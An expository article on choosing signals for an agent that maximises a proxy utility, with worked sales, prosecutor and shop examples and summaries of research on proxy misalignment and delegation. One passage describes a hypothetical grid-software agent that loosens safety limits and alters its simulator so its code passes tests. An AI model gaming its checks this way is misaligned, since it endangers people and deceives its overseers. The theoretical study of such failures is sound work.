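# Choosing signals for an agent that optimises a proxy instead of the true utility

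## The model and how its expected utilities are computed

Choosing signals for an agent that optimises a proxy is a problem in decision theory and the economics of information. A selector decides what information an actor receives, and the actor then chooses an action to maximise its own measure, the proxy utility. The selector judges the result by a different measure, the true utility. It can influence the actor only through the information it provides, because it cannot pay the actor, rule out actions or change the proxy.

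Such situations are common. A school decides how finely to grade its students, and employers hire based on the grades. A firm decides which customer details a salesperson sees on screen, and the salesperson, who is paid on commission, decides what to sell. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the economic literature, distinguishes three ways of influencing what people do: changing their incentives, making an outcome easier for them to reach, and providing them with information. Choosing signals is an example of the third.

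Better information helps the actor by the actor's own measure. Whether it also helps the selector depends on how the actor uses it, so the effect on the selector has to be calculated.

### The parts of the model

The world is in exactly one of finitely many states, and the actor does not know which. The selector and the actor share a prior, p, which gives the probability of each state before any signal arrives. The actor has a fixed list of actions. For every action a and state ω, the true utility U(a, ω) is the value the selector assigns to the outcome, and the proxy utility V(a, ω) is the value the actor assigns to it. U is called "true" because the selector judges outcomes by it, whether or not it is a good measure.

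A signal structure is a rule that the selector fixes in advance. It gives the probability π(s | ω) of each signal s in each state ω. Under full disclosure, every state has its own signal, so the actor always learns the state. If the selector sends the same signal in every state, the actor learns nothing about the state. Most structures fall between these extremes. Some pool states, sending the same signal in several states so that the actor cannot tell them apart. Others randomise, always sending a signal in one state but sending it only some of the time in another. In the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Annie Liang describes the structures without randomness as partitions. A partition divides the states into groups, and the actor learns which group contains the actual state. One partition refines another if it splits some of the groups and merges none.

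Kamenica sets out the order of moves in six steps. The selector chooses a signal structure, and the actor sees the structure. Chance draws the state from the prior, then draws the signal according to the probabilities that the structure gives for that state. The actor sees the signal and then acts.

After seeing the signal, the actor updates the prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected V, even if the selector would prefer another. If two actions tie, the actor takes the one the selector prefers, following the convention in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011).

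### Four steps from signal structure to expected utility

Given a signal structure, the calculation of the selector's expected utility runs as follows.

1. For each signal s, find how often it occurs, P(s) = Σ p(ω) π(s | ω), with the sum running over all states. Then find the posterior, the probabilities of the states once the actor has seen s. By Bayes' rule the posterior probability of ω is q(ω) = p(ω) π(s | ω) / P(s).
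2. For each action, compute its expected proxy utility at that posterior, Σ q(ω) V(a, ω). The action with the highest figure is the proxy-optimal action, and the actor takes it.
3. Compute the expected true utility of that same action, Σ q(ω) U(a, ω). This number, which depends on nothing but the posterior, is the selector's value function, W(q).
4. Average over the signals, weighting each by how often it occurs: Σ P(s) W(q), where q is the posterior that belongs to s.

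The calculation uses V only in step 2, to pick the action, and U only in step 3, to value that action, so the two scales never need comparing. Doubling every V, or adding ten to each, changes neither the actor's choices nor the selector's result.

The posteriors, weighted by how often each signal occurs, must average to the prior, since a signal that makes a state look more likely has to go with other signals that make it look less likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no further restriction, so for any set of posteriors with the right average, some signal structure produces it.

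Two more definitions complete the vocabulary. The true-optimal action at a posterior is the one with the highest expected U, the action a perfectly loyal actor would take on the same information. Regret is the expected U lost because the actor takes the proxy-optimal action instead:

regret at q = (highest expected U of any action at q) − W(q)

Averaging this over the signals gives the regret of the whole structure. Regret is never negative, and it is zero wherever the proxy-optimal action also maximises the true utility. The comparison holds the information fixed, so regret excludes what the selector loses because the actor knows too little. For example, an actor with no information can have zero regret and still achieve a low expected true utility.

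Replacing each signal with the action it leads to is often convenient. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that any result the selector can reach with some signal structure, it can also reach with one whose signals are recommended actions that the actor follows. The actor follows a recommendation only if it meets the obedience constraint, which requires that, at the posterior the recommendation produces, the recommended action is at least as good, by V, as every other action.

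### A head office and its salesperson

A head office decides what a salesperson sees of each customer before making an offer. Each customer needs a specialist plan (E), is ordinary (O) or is easily misled (S). The salesperson can offer a specialist plan, a standard plan or a high-fee plan. V is the commission, and U is the benefit to the customer, which is what the head office cares about in this example. The commissions can be read as averages that already allow for refused offers, so the high-fee plan pays well with easily misled customers and badly with everyone else.

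| Plan offered | V with E | V with O | V with S | U with E | U with O | U with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| Standard | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| High-fee | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The shares of the three types are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. For E and O customers, the plan that pays the highest commission is also the one that benefits the customer most. For S customers, commission and benefit conflict, because the high-fee plan earns the salesperson 9 and leaves the customer 6 worse off.

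Suppose first that the office shows nothing. The posterior is then the prior, and the expected commissions are

- specialist: 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.9
- standard: 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.0
- high-fee: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.9

The salesperson sells everyone the standard plan, which has an expected V of 5.0 and an expected U of 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. The expected U would have been 2.2 for the specialist plan and −1.8 for the high-fee plan, so the standard plan is also the true-optimal one and regret is zero.

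Now let the office reveal only E: the screen shows a flag if the customer needs a specialist plan and stays blank otherwise. The flag appears for 0.2 of customers. The salesperson then compares commissions of 8, 5 and 1, sells the specialist plan, and the customer gets 10. The blank screen appears for the other 0.8. Its posterior is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for O and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for S, and the expected commissions are

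- specialist: 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.625
- standard: 5
- high-fee: 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 9 = 4.625

The standard plan comes out ahead again, though by much less than before, with an expected U of 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 5 = 5.625 at this posterior. Averaging over the two screens gives an expected U of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.625 = 6.5 and an expected V of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6. Regret is still zero, because at the blank screen the specialist plan would give customers 0.25 and the high-fee plan −2.25.

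Under full disclosure each type has its own signal, so the plan each customer gets can be read directly from the table. E customers get the specialist plan (V 8, U 10), O customers the standard plan (V 5, U 6) and S customers the high-fee plan (V 9, U −6). Expected V is 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.8. Expected U is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × (−6) = 3.2, which is worse for customers than if the salesperson had known nothing. All the regret comes from S customers, who would have had a U of 5 instead of −6 with the standard plan. They lose 11 each and make up 0.3 of customers, so the expected regret is 3.3.

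Three types allow five partitions, and the same arithmetic covers the two that remain.

| What the salesperson learns | Plans sold to E, O, S | Expected V | Expected U | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | standard, standard, standard | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Whether the customer is E | specialist, standard, standard | 5.6 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Whether the customer is S | standard, standard, high-fee | 6.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
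| Whether the customer is O | high-fee, standard, high-fee | 5.4 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| The exact type | specialist, standard, high-fee | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The expected proxy utility V rises from 5.0 with no signal to 5.6 when the signal reveals E and 6.8 under full disclosure, while the expected true utility rises from 5.5 to 6.5 and then drops to 3.2. Refining the signal can never lower expected V, because an actor with finer information can always ignore the extra detail. For example, a salesperson who learns to tell S from O could go on selling the standard plan to both. Switching the S customers, who are 0.3 of all customers, to the high-fee plan adds 4 in commission on each, which accounts for the whole rise of 1.2 from 5.6 to 6.8.

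U has no such guarantee, and it can fall and then rise as the agent learns more. If the office first reveals only whether a customer is ordinary, U falls from 5.5 to 1.2, then rises to 3.2 with full disclosure.

The office cannot beat 6.5 with any other structure, even a random one. Whatever the salesperson sees, an E customer gets at most 10, an O customer at most 6 and an S customer at most 5, which are the values of the best plan for each type. The average therefore cannot exceed 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5, and revealing only E reaches that figure. A loyal salesperson with full information would do no better. Full disclosure also distinguishes O from S, but this has no value to customers even when the salesperson is loyal, since the standard plan is best for both types.

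The result depends on s, the share of S customers behind the blank screen. The high-fee plan pays 2 + 7s in expected commission, which exceeds the standard plan's 5 once s passes 3/7, or about 0.43. The actual share is 0.375. The salesperson is indifferent at the switching point, so the highest expected V available is continuous there, though its slope changes. The selector's value function, W, drops from about 5.6 to about −2.6 because the plan changes and customers bear the full difference. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, finds the same drop in a model with two states and two actions, at the belief where the agent changes its mind. If the share of S customers were above 3/7, the blank screen would lead the salesperson to choose the high-fee plan, and the best signal would be harder to find.

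The result also depends on the salesperson being unable to spot S customers unaided. In their survey *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) give the general lesson that a designer has less influence over people who already have information of their own. If the salesperson can already recognise S customers, the office can only choose the third row of the table, the last row, or something in between, and can get at most 3.2.

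### What commitment means

The selector commits to the signal structure before anyone knows the state. The head office, for example, could configure its sales screen with a field for specialist needs and no other field. This setting applies to every customer, and the office makes no exceptions after seeing a particular file.

The selector can commit without ever knowing the state. Bergemann and Morris stress that the signals need only depend on the state. In their example, a doctor does not know what a patient has but can choose a test that will reveal it with more or less precision. A head office could likewise have customers fill in a questionnaire that identifies specialist needs, and never learn who is easily misled.

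The actor must also know the rule. A blank screen leads to the posterior of 0.625 and 0.375 only because the salesperson knows that E customers always carry a flag. If the office showed and hid flags without a fixed rule, step 1 would have no fixed probabilities to use.

In the sales example, the office would have no reason to depart from the rule even if it could, because every customer gets the plan with the highest U. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, by contrast, a prosecutor (the selector) wants a conviction whatever the facts, so U is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. A judge (the actor) has V of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with full disclosure the judge convicts the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty.

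The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always yields an incriminating result for the guilty and yields one for the innocent with probability 3/7. The incriminating result then occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of these results come from guilty defendants, so the posterior probability of guilt is 0.5. This leaves the judge indifferent, and ties are resolved in the prosecutor's favour, so the judge convicts. Convictions rise to 60 per cent, although the judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Since the prosecutor always prefers a conviction, regret is 1 with no evidence, 0.7 with full disclosure and 0.4 with this investigation.

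The scheme fails unless the prosecutor can commit to reporting results truthfully, because after an exculpatory result the prosecutor would prefer to report an incriminating one. A judge who expected this would ignore the report, rely on the prior of 0.3 and acquit every defendant.

A signal can be an action rather than a message. In a model of speeding in Kamenica's review, the signal is where police patrol. Suppose there are 100 miles of road, 20 officers who can each watch one mile, and a fine worth 2.5 times what a driver gains by speeding on a mile. If the officers scatter at random, the expected fine is only 0.5 of that gain, and drivers speed everywhere. If the officers always watch the same 20 miles, drivers speed on the other 80. If they scatter each day over the same 50 miles, and drivers know which 50, the chance of a fine there is 40 per cent. The expected fine then equals the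 gain, and drivers speed only on the other half. On any given day the force would be tempted to send its officers to where the speeding is. Once drivers expected it to do so, the patrols would no longer deter them from speeding on the watched half.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where law or procedure makes commitment realistic. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, schools publish their grading policies, and medical researchers register a trial before they enrol any patients. Bergemann and Morris accept that the commitment assumption may be problematic in many settings but defend it as a benchmark. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as in any other communication game with the same preferences, so the figures computed under commitment are upper bounds for a selector who cannot commit.

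### Persuasion and delegation

Economists have studied related problems for decades under other names. Kamenica and Gentzkow call what the selector does here "Bayesian persuasion", and "information design" is a near synonym. Work on delegation, which goes back to Bengt Holmström around 1980, concerns limits on actions. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) describes a principal who faces a biased agent and can restrict either the agent's information (persuasion) or the agent's discretion (delegation).

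Papers in these literatures mostly describe two parties with their own interests, such as a prosecutor and a judge or a regulator and a monopolist, and seldom refer to a proxy and a true utility. Those terms are closer to the vocabulary of work on artificial intelligence. For instance, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that maximises a "proxy utility function" covering only some of the things its human designer values. The mathematics of choosing signals is the same in either vocabulary, because the four steps use V only to predict an action, regardless of where V came from.

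The interpretation of the result depends on what V represents. If V is a person's real interest, the rise in commission from 5.6 to 6.8 under full disclosure benefits that person, and a social planner might want to weigh it against the customers' loss. The rise has no value in itself if V is only a stand-in for U.

The economics papers reverse the notation used here. Kamenica and Gentzkow write u for the actor's utility and v for the selector's, and Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use U and V in the same way.

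## When the proxy-optimal action is also the true-optimal one

Regret is zero at a posterior where the proxy-optimal action is also the true-optimal one, however much the values of U and V differ. Whether the two actions are the same depends on how V relates to U and on which posteriors the signals produce.

### Agreement at every posterior

U and V lead to the same choice at every posterior if V is a positive multiple of U plus a term that depends only on the state:

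V(a, ω) = k U(a, ω) + g(ω), with k > 0

To see why, take the average over the states at any posterior q:

Σ q(ω) V(a, ω) = k Σ q(ω) U(a, ω) + Σ q(ω) g(ω)

The last sum does not depend on the action, so it shifts all actions equally. Multiplying by k changes the gaps between actions but not their order. The action with the highest expected V therefore has the highest expected U, and regret is zero under every signal structure.

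In the sales example, the head office could pay the salesperson half of each customer's benefit plus a flat 4 for every easily misled customer, whatever the plan. The flat payment would make those customers more lucrative without changing what the salesperson offers them. A bonus of 4 for every high-fee plan depends on the action, so it can change the offer. An ordinary customer would then bring in 3 with the standard plan and 4 with the high-fee plan, so the salesperson would offer the high-fee plan.

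If there are only two actions, and each is truly better in some state, the actor and selector agree at every posterior only if V has the form above. The actor switches actions where their expected V is equal, and the selector would switch where their expected U is equal. These points coincide only if one action's advantage over the other under V is the same positive multiple of its advantage under U in every state, which is the formula above rearranged. With more actions, the formula has to hold only for those that could be the best choice.

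The commissions meet this weaker requirement for E and O customers. Choosing the specialist plan over the standard plan raises the commission by 3 and the customer's benefit by 5 for an E customer, and lowers them by the same amounts for an O customer. The change in commission is therefore 0.6 times the change in benefit in both cases. So in any group of E and O customers, the specialist plan is better than the standard plan on both measures once more than half are E. The high-fee plan does not fit the formula, but it is never the best plan for such a group on either measure.

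Even if V puts the right action first in each state, pooling states can cause regret. Suppose the specialist plan paid 14 with E customers instead of 8. The salesperson would still choose correctly for any E or O customer whose type was visible. But if the screen showed only whether a customer was S, E customers would make up 2/7 of the rest. The specialist plan would pay 14 × 2/7 + 2 × 5/7 = 5.43 against 5 for the standard plan, so the salesperson would sell it to the whole group. Those customers would get 3.57 on average instead of 5.71. Telling the salesperson which customers are E would remove this regret.

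### Agreement at the posteriors that occur

A structure with few signals produces few posteriors, and U and V need to agree on the best action only at those. Under full disclosure, V must rank the right action first in every state, whereas with no signal it must do so only at the prior. The screen that flags E customers has zero regret because U and V agree at both of its posteriors, even though they conflict over S customers.

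In a group of O and S customers, the salesperson switches to the high-fee plan when the share s of S customers exceeds 3/7. The table shows what customers lose below and above that threshold.

| Share of S | V, standard | V, high-fee | U, standard | U, high-fee | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.40 | 5.80 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 4.80 | 5.60 | −2.40 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 5.15 | 5.55 | −2.70 | 8.25 |
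| 1.00 | 5 | 9.00 | 5.00 | −6.00 | 11.00 |

The high-fee plan is worse for customers at every value of s. Regret jumps from zero to about 8.1 just past the threshold, then climbs to 11 as the share of S customers approaches one.

Adding E customers to the group raises the threshold, because the high-fee plan earns less with them than with O customers. If E customers make up a share t of the group, the high-fee plan beats the standard plan only when the share of S customers exceeds (3 + t)/7. With no signal, t is 0.2 and the threshold is about 0.46, while the actual share of S is 0.3. Flagging the E customers lowers the threshold to 3/7 (about 0.43) and raises the share of S among the rest to 0.375. The useful signal therefore also removes most of the safety margin.

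### When the proxy is close to the true utility

The proxy-optimal action is sometimes only slightly worse than the true-optimal one. In a group with 54 per cent E customers, 16 per cent O and 30 per cent S, the standard plan pays 5.00 in expected commission and the specialist plan pays 4.94, so the salesperson chooses the standard plan. Customers would get 5.16 from the standard plan and 5.26 from the specialist plan, so they lose 0.10.

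A general bound covers such cases. Suppose V differs from U by at most e for every action in every state. Their expected values then differ by at most e at every posterior. If a is the proxy-optimal action and b the true-optimal one,

expected U of a ≥ expected V of a − e
≥ expected V of b − e
≥ expected U of b − 2e

The outer steps hold because U and V are close, and the middle step holds because a has the highest expected V. Regret is therefore at most 2e at each posterior, so its average under any signal structure is also at most 2e.

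The factor of two cannot be improved. Suppose e is 1, b is worth 10 and a is worth 8.01. If V is 1 too low for b and 1 too high for a, the actor compares 9 with 9.01 and takes a, for a regret of 1.99.

Adding a state-dependent term to V or multiplying V by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choices, so V can be adjusted in these ways before measuring e. The largest gap in the sales table is 15, for the high-fee plan with S customers, which gives a bound of 30. Subtracting 7.5 from every commission on S customers reduces the largest gap to 7.5 and the bound to 15. The worst actual regret is 11, so the bound is of little use here, but it becomes informative when e is small compared with the differences in U that matter to the selector. Aiming for a small e makes sense if U and V differ by accident, though a selector may also make them differ on purpose.

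A small error in the proxy can lose the agent all the true reward it could have earned. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that moves from state to state over a long time and maximises its average reward. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward, M, but commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state afterwards. The proxy is exact except at one stepping stone on the way to the goal, where it gives a reward of M/20 instead of 0. Pursuing the goal earns less than M/20 per period on average, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays on the stepping stone for ever. The 2e bound still holds, but with e = M/20 it allows a loss of M/10 per period, which is more than the agent could have earned.

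### The proxy as a noisy estimate

Many proxies are measurements of U that contain random error. Suppose each option's U comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The actor sees a score for each option, equal to its U plus independent normal noise with mean 0, and takes the option with the highest score. For an option with score x and noise variance v, Bayes' rule gives

expected U = x / (1 + v)

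A score of 3 with noise variance 4 implies an expected U of 3/5 = 0.6, while a score of 2 with noise variance 0.5 implies 2/1.5 = 1.33. The actor takes the higher-scoring option, so regret is 0.73. Noisy measurement produces more extreme scores, so an actor that compares raw scores tends to favour the options it knows least about.

If all options have the same noise variance, the formula divides every score by the same number, so their order stays the same. With a variance of 1, scores of 3 and 2 imply expected values of 1.5 and 1. The actor chooses the right option but overestimates its value. This overestimate grows with the number of options. With ten options and the same variance, the highest score averages about 2.18, while the option with that score is worth about 1.09 on average.

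Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Robust Delegation*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates it with a coach who picks basketball players by height. Taller players tend to be better, so the method has some merit, but the team will be less able than that trend suggests.

Even when all scores are equally noisy, the option with the highest score may not have the highest expected U if the options come from groups with different averages. With a noise variance of 1, a score of 3 in a group that averages 0 implies an expected U of 1.5, whereas a score of 2.5 in a group that averages 2 implies 2.25. The shape of the noise matters too. Demski and Garrabrant consider a score that is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. An option worth −1 may then score 9, while one worth 2 scores −8. A Bayesian would infer both values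 correctly, since the alternatives, 19 and −18, are practically impossible under the prior, but an actor that maximises the score would take the option worth −1.

A selector who designs the scores can correct them before the actor sees them, by showing 0.6 and 1.33 instead of 3 and 2. The actor then chooses correctly without changing how it decides. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such Bayesian estimates are often too hard to compute and are only as trustworthy as the prior. They also describe a different failure, in which optimisation pushes towards options far outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated.

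### A proxy that omits part of the true utility

The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows how strong optimisation can cause this second failure when the proxy leaves something out. A human gives a robot a proxy to maximise, under these assumptions:

- The world is described by L numbers, called attributes, each with a lower bound.
- U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A combination of attributes is feasible only if its cost, C, is at most zero, and C is continuous and rises with every attribute.
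- The proxy is continuous, depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those.
- The robot moves through feasible combinations until the proxy reaches, or comes as close as possible to, its highest feasible value.

The robot faces no uncertainty, so signals play no part. Because the robot brings about a combination of attributes, that combination corresponds to an action in the model of selector and actor.

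Their first theorem is that if the robot settles at a combination of attributes, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the robot could lower it a little without affecting the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This would raise its score, so it would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content platform that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

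Suppose all lower bounds are zero and the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two attributes at 6, so U is 18. Raising revenue and engagement at first increases U, which peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is 10 at that point and can still rise, so the robot keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement reach about 7.07 and the other attributes reach zero. The proxy and U are then both 14.1.

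Their second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of combinations with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to something infeasible or bad. If the condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy and every level u, the robot drives U to u or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

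The proof starts from the highest proxy value that a feasible combination of attributes can have while U is at least u. Compactness ensures that some combination attains this value. From that combination, the robot can lower an omitted attribute further and put the freed resources into the attributes the proxy includes, which gives a feasible combination with a higher proxy value. Every feasible combination with a proxy value above the starting one has U below u, so a robot that maximises the proxy must end up at one of these.

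Compactness follows if U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, the marginal cost of each attribute never falls below some positive amount, and each attribute has diminishing returns, with the gain in U per unit of cost shrinking towards zero as the attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two cases in which following the proxy helps. If the robot cannot affect the attributes the proxy omits, and the proxy values the others as U does, then the proxy agrees with U on every state the robot can reach. Near the starting point, small improvements in the proxy also raise U if the proxy covers the attributes that yield the most U per unit of resources used and the robot wastes no resources.

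NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020, but its referees questioned how much these results establish. One objected that the results depend heavily on the assumptions of strict increase, which make all attributes compete for the same resources. An omitted attribute that used no resources, or that helped to produce something in the proxy, would not have to fall. Another referee pointed out that the designer would need to know U to tell which attributes yield the most, and could then give U to the robot. The same referee doubted that holding omitted attributes constant is desirable, since a robot in a garden would have to keep cutting a growing tree back to its original height.

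### When an omission does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. In his example there are two attributes, x and y, with lower bounds of zero. The true utility U is x + y, feasibility requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x. The robot ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where U is 4.25. That is worse than starting at x = y = 3, where U is 6, but slightly better than starting at x = y = 2, where U is 4. The feasible set is compact in both cases, so compactness does not determine whether the robot does harm, though the lower bound on y limits how much it can do.

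Compactness is also too demanding, because it excludes every U that has a lower bound. In the same example, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all combinations as before. The robot behaves identically and misses the best outcome in the same way, but U no longer satisfies compactness.

He proposes two conditions in its place. Under *Minimal Balance*, every truly best feasible combination has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Since the robot drives all omitted attributes to their minimum, it cannot end at a truly best combination. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible combination that minimises that attribute is worse than today's. The robot must then end at a worse combination than the one it started with.

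Neth defines ideal proxy loss, or regret, as the highest feasible U minus the U that the robot reaches. In his example, the best combination is x = y ≈ 3.32, which gives a U of 6.64, so the ideal loss is 2.40 wherever the robot starts. Actual proxy loss is the U at the starting point minus the U that the robot reaches. It is 1.75 from x = y = 3 and −0.25 from x = y = 2.

An incomplete proxy can have zero regret. In another of Neth's examples, U is x + 2y, the sum of x and y may not exceed 5, and the proxy is y alone. The robot puts everything into y. This also maximises U, because a unit of y adds twice as much to U as a unit of x, and both count equally toward the limit.

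The two balance conditions assume nearly what they are used to prove. The first theorem shows where the robot ends up, and Minimal Balance amounts to assuming that this is not the best place. The conditions are still more useful than compactness, because a designer can judge them without knowing U in full, by asking whether the best outcome would devote nothing to what the proxy omits. All these results concern where optimisation ends, and Neth acknowledges that they do not predict how soon U starts to fall.

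### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about U a proxy must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to optimise. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and U depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

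They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two benchmarks. The higher benchmark is the best result available to an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the true utility, U. For instance, a robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie still, which is useless but harmless. The lower benchmark is the result of skilfully pursuing an objective unrelated to U. A highly capable robot doing this might rearrange the world in ways that people would find disastrous.

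Their main theorem gives the least information about U that a proxy must contain to keep the expected result at or above the threshold, T. Let B be the average result of pursuing the best unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, find how likely a well-informed agent would be to achieve it if it tried, averaged over possible environments. Let α be the highest such figure for any outcome. Then, in bits,

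information ≥ (1/α) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

The bracketed expression reflects how hard it is to single out a safe outcome. The factor 1/α appears because that outcome might be unattainable, so the proxy must also correctly rank the alternatives, and the alternatives to those.

The bound depends heavily on its inputs. With T at 0.5, B at 0.01 and α at one in a million, the bracket is about 2.3 and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. A designer could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing one outcome, meaning everything a coding agent will ever observe, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Because the bracket depends on B only through a logarithm, it reaches terabytes only if B is extremely close to zero.

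The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Real preferences violate this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, where α becomes the chance of reaching the group. Their argument that this chance stays tiny assumes that all outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments. If a safe group were broad enough for a capable agent to reach it in almost any environment, α would be close to one and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

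Their example of the danger is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a proxy that counts outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. It would probably need to understand the grid to do either.

A weaker agent can benefit from the same imperfect proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive limit on information, some proxy within that limit beats the uninformed benchmark if the agent optimises gently enough. The result requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their actual outcomes. In practice, developers restrain optimisation by keeping the agent close to an earlier policy or by stopping its training early. Marklund and colleagues note that both methods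 can be understood as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment, which makes them similar to a selector withholding information.

### Delegating every decision and delegating one kind

Regret measures how much worse the actor does than a loyal actor with the same information. A person deciding whether to delegate instead compares what the actor would achieve with what she would achieve by deciding herself. An actor with considerable regret can still be worth using if it knows much more than she does.

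Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* when a selector who could decide for herself should delegate instead. They begin with an actor who shares her values but not her beliefs. Kevin Dorst and others proved in 2021 that she is willing to delegate every possible decision to this actor if and only if she *totally trusts* them. Total trust means that, for any quantity X and any number t, if she learned that the actor's expected value for X was at least t, her own would be at least t too.

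The paper's two-state example can be told as a story about a shop. The weather will be wet or dry, and the owner thinks each is equally likely. Stocking umbrellas earns 1 if it is wet and loses 1 if it is dry, and stocking sunglasses does the reverse, so the owner expects 0 from either. Her assistant is better informed. He gives wet weather a probability of 0.8 when it is going to be wet, and dry weather a probability of 0.9 when it is going to be dry.

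- Before wet weather, the assistant expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from umbrellas and −0.6 from sunglasses, and stocks umbrellas.
- Before dry weather, the assistant expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from umbrellas and 0.8 from sunglasses, and stocks sunglasses.

Delegating therefore earns 1 whatever the weather. The owner also totally trusts the assistant, because in each state the assistant's probabilities are closer to the truth than hers. The assistant can still make mistakes. If it were offered a deal that gains 1 in wet weather and loses 5 in dry weather, it would decline even when wet weather was coming. The owner would have declined too, so she loses nothing by delegating.

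If the assistant earns a private commission of c on umbrellas, its choice before wet weather stays the same. Before dry weather, umbrellas are worth −0.8 + c to the assistant and sunglasses 0.8, so it still makes the right choice for any c up to 1.6. The assistant's values can therefore differ a lot from the true utility without changing this decision.

Because of the same commission, the owner should not delegate every decision. Suppose she must stock one of two brands of umbrella, and one earns her 0.1 more in any weather. If the other brand carries a commission of 0.5, the assistant orders it, and the owner earns 0.1 less than if she had chosen herself.

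Herrmann and colleagues prove more generally that the selector is willing to delegate every decision only if the actor shares every strict preference she has between two acts after learning the actor's beliefs and values. She must also never consider one event less likely than another if the actor considers it more likely. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment.

The proof turns any single disagreement into a decision that the selector would not delegate. In such a disagreement, the actor would choose b over a if it had certain beliefs and values, but the selector, knowing that the actor had them, would prefer a. The proof constructs two new acts that yield the same thing unless the actor has those beliefs and values, in which case one yields a and the other yields b. The actor chooses the act that can yield b, so the selector expects to lose by delegating the choice.

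The argument requires a range of possible acts wide enough for this decision to arise, and an actor who is certain of its own beliefs and values. The shop assistant lacks that certainty. Before wet weather, the assistant gives a probability of 0.2 to dry weather, in which the assistant's forecast would be different. The choice of umbrella brands shows directly that delegation can fail in the shop too.

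Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the selector will be offered a ticket at price x that is worth 1 if it rains. She gives rain a probability of 0.5, and the actor will give it either 0.6 or 0.4. She is sure that the actor is underconfident, and that it will rain if the actor says 0.6 and stay dry if it says 0.4. The actor buys the ticket if the price is below its own probability of rain.

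| Price x | Selector's expected gain alone | Expected gain if she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

She never does worse by delegating, whatever the price. But if she heard the actor say 0.6 and the price were 0.9, she would want to buy and the actor would refuse.

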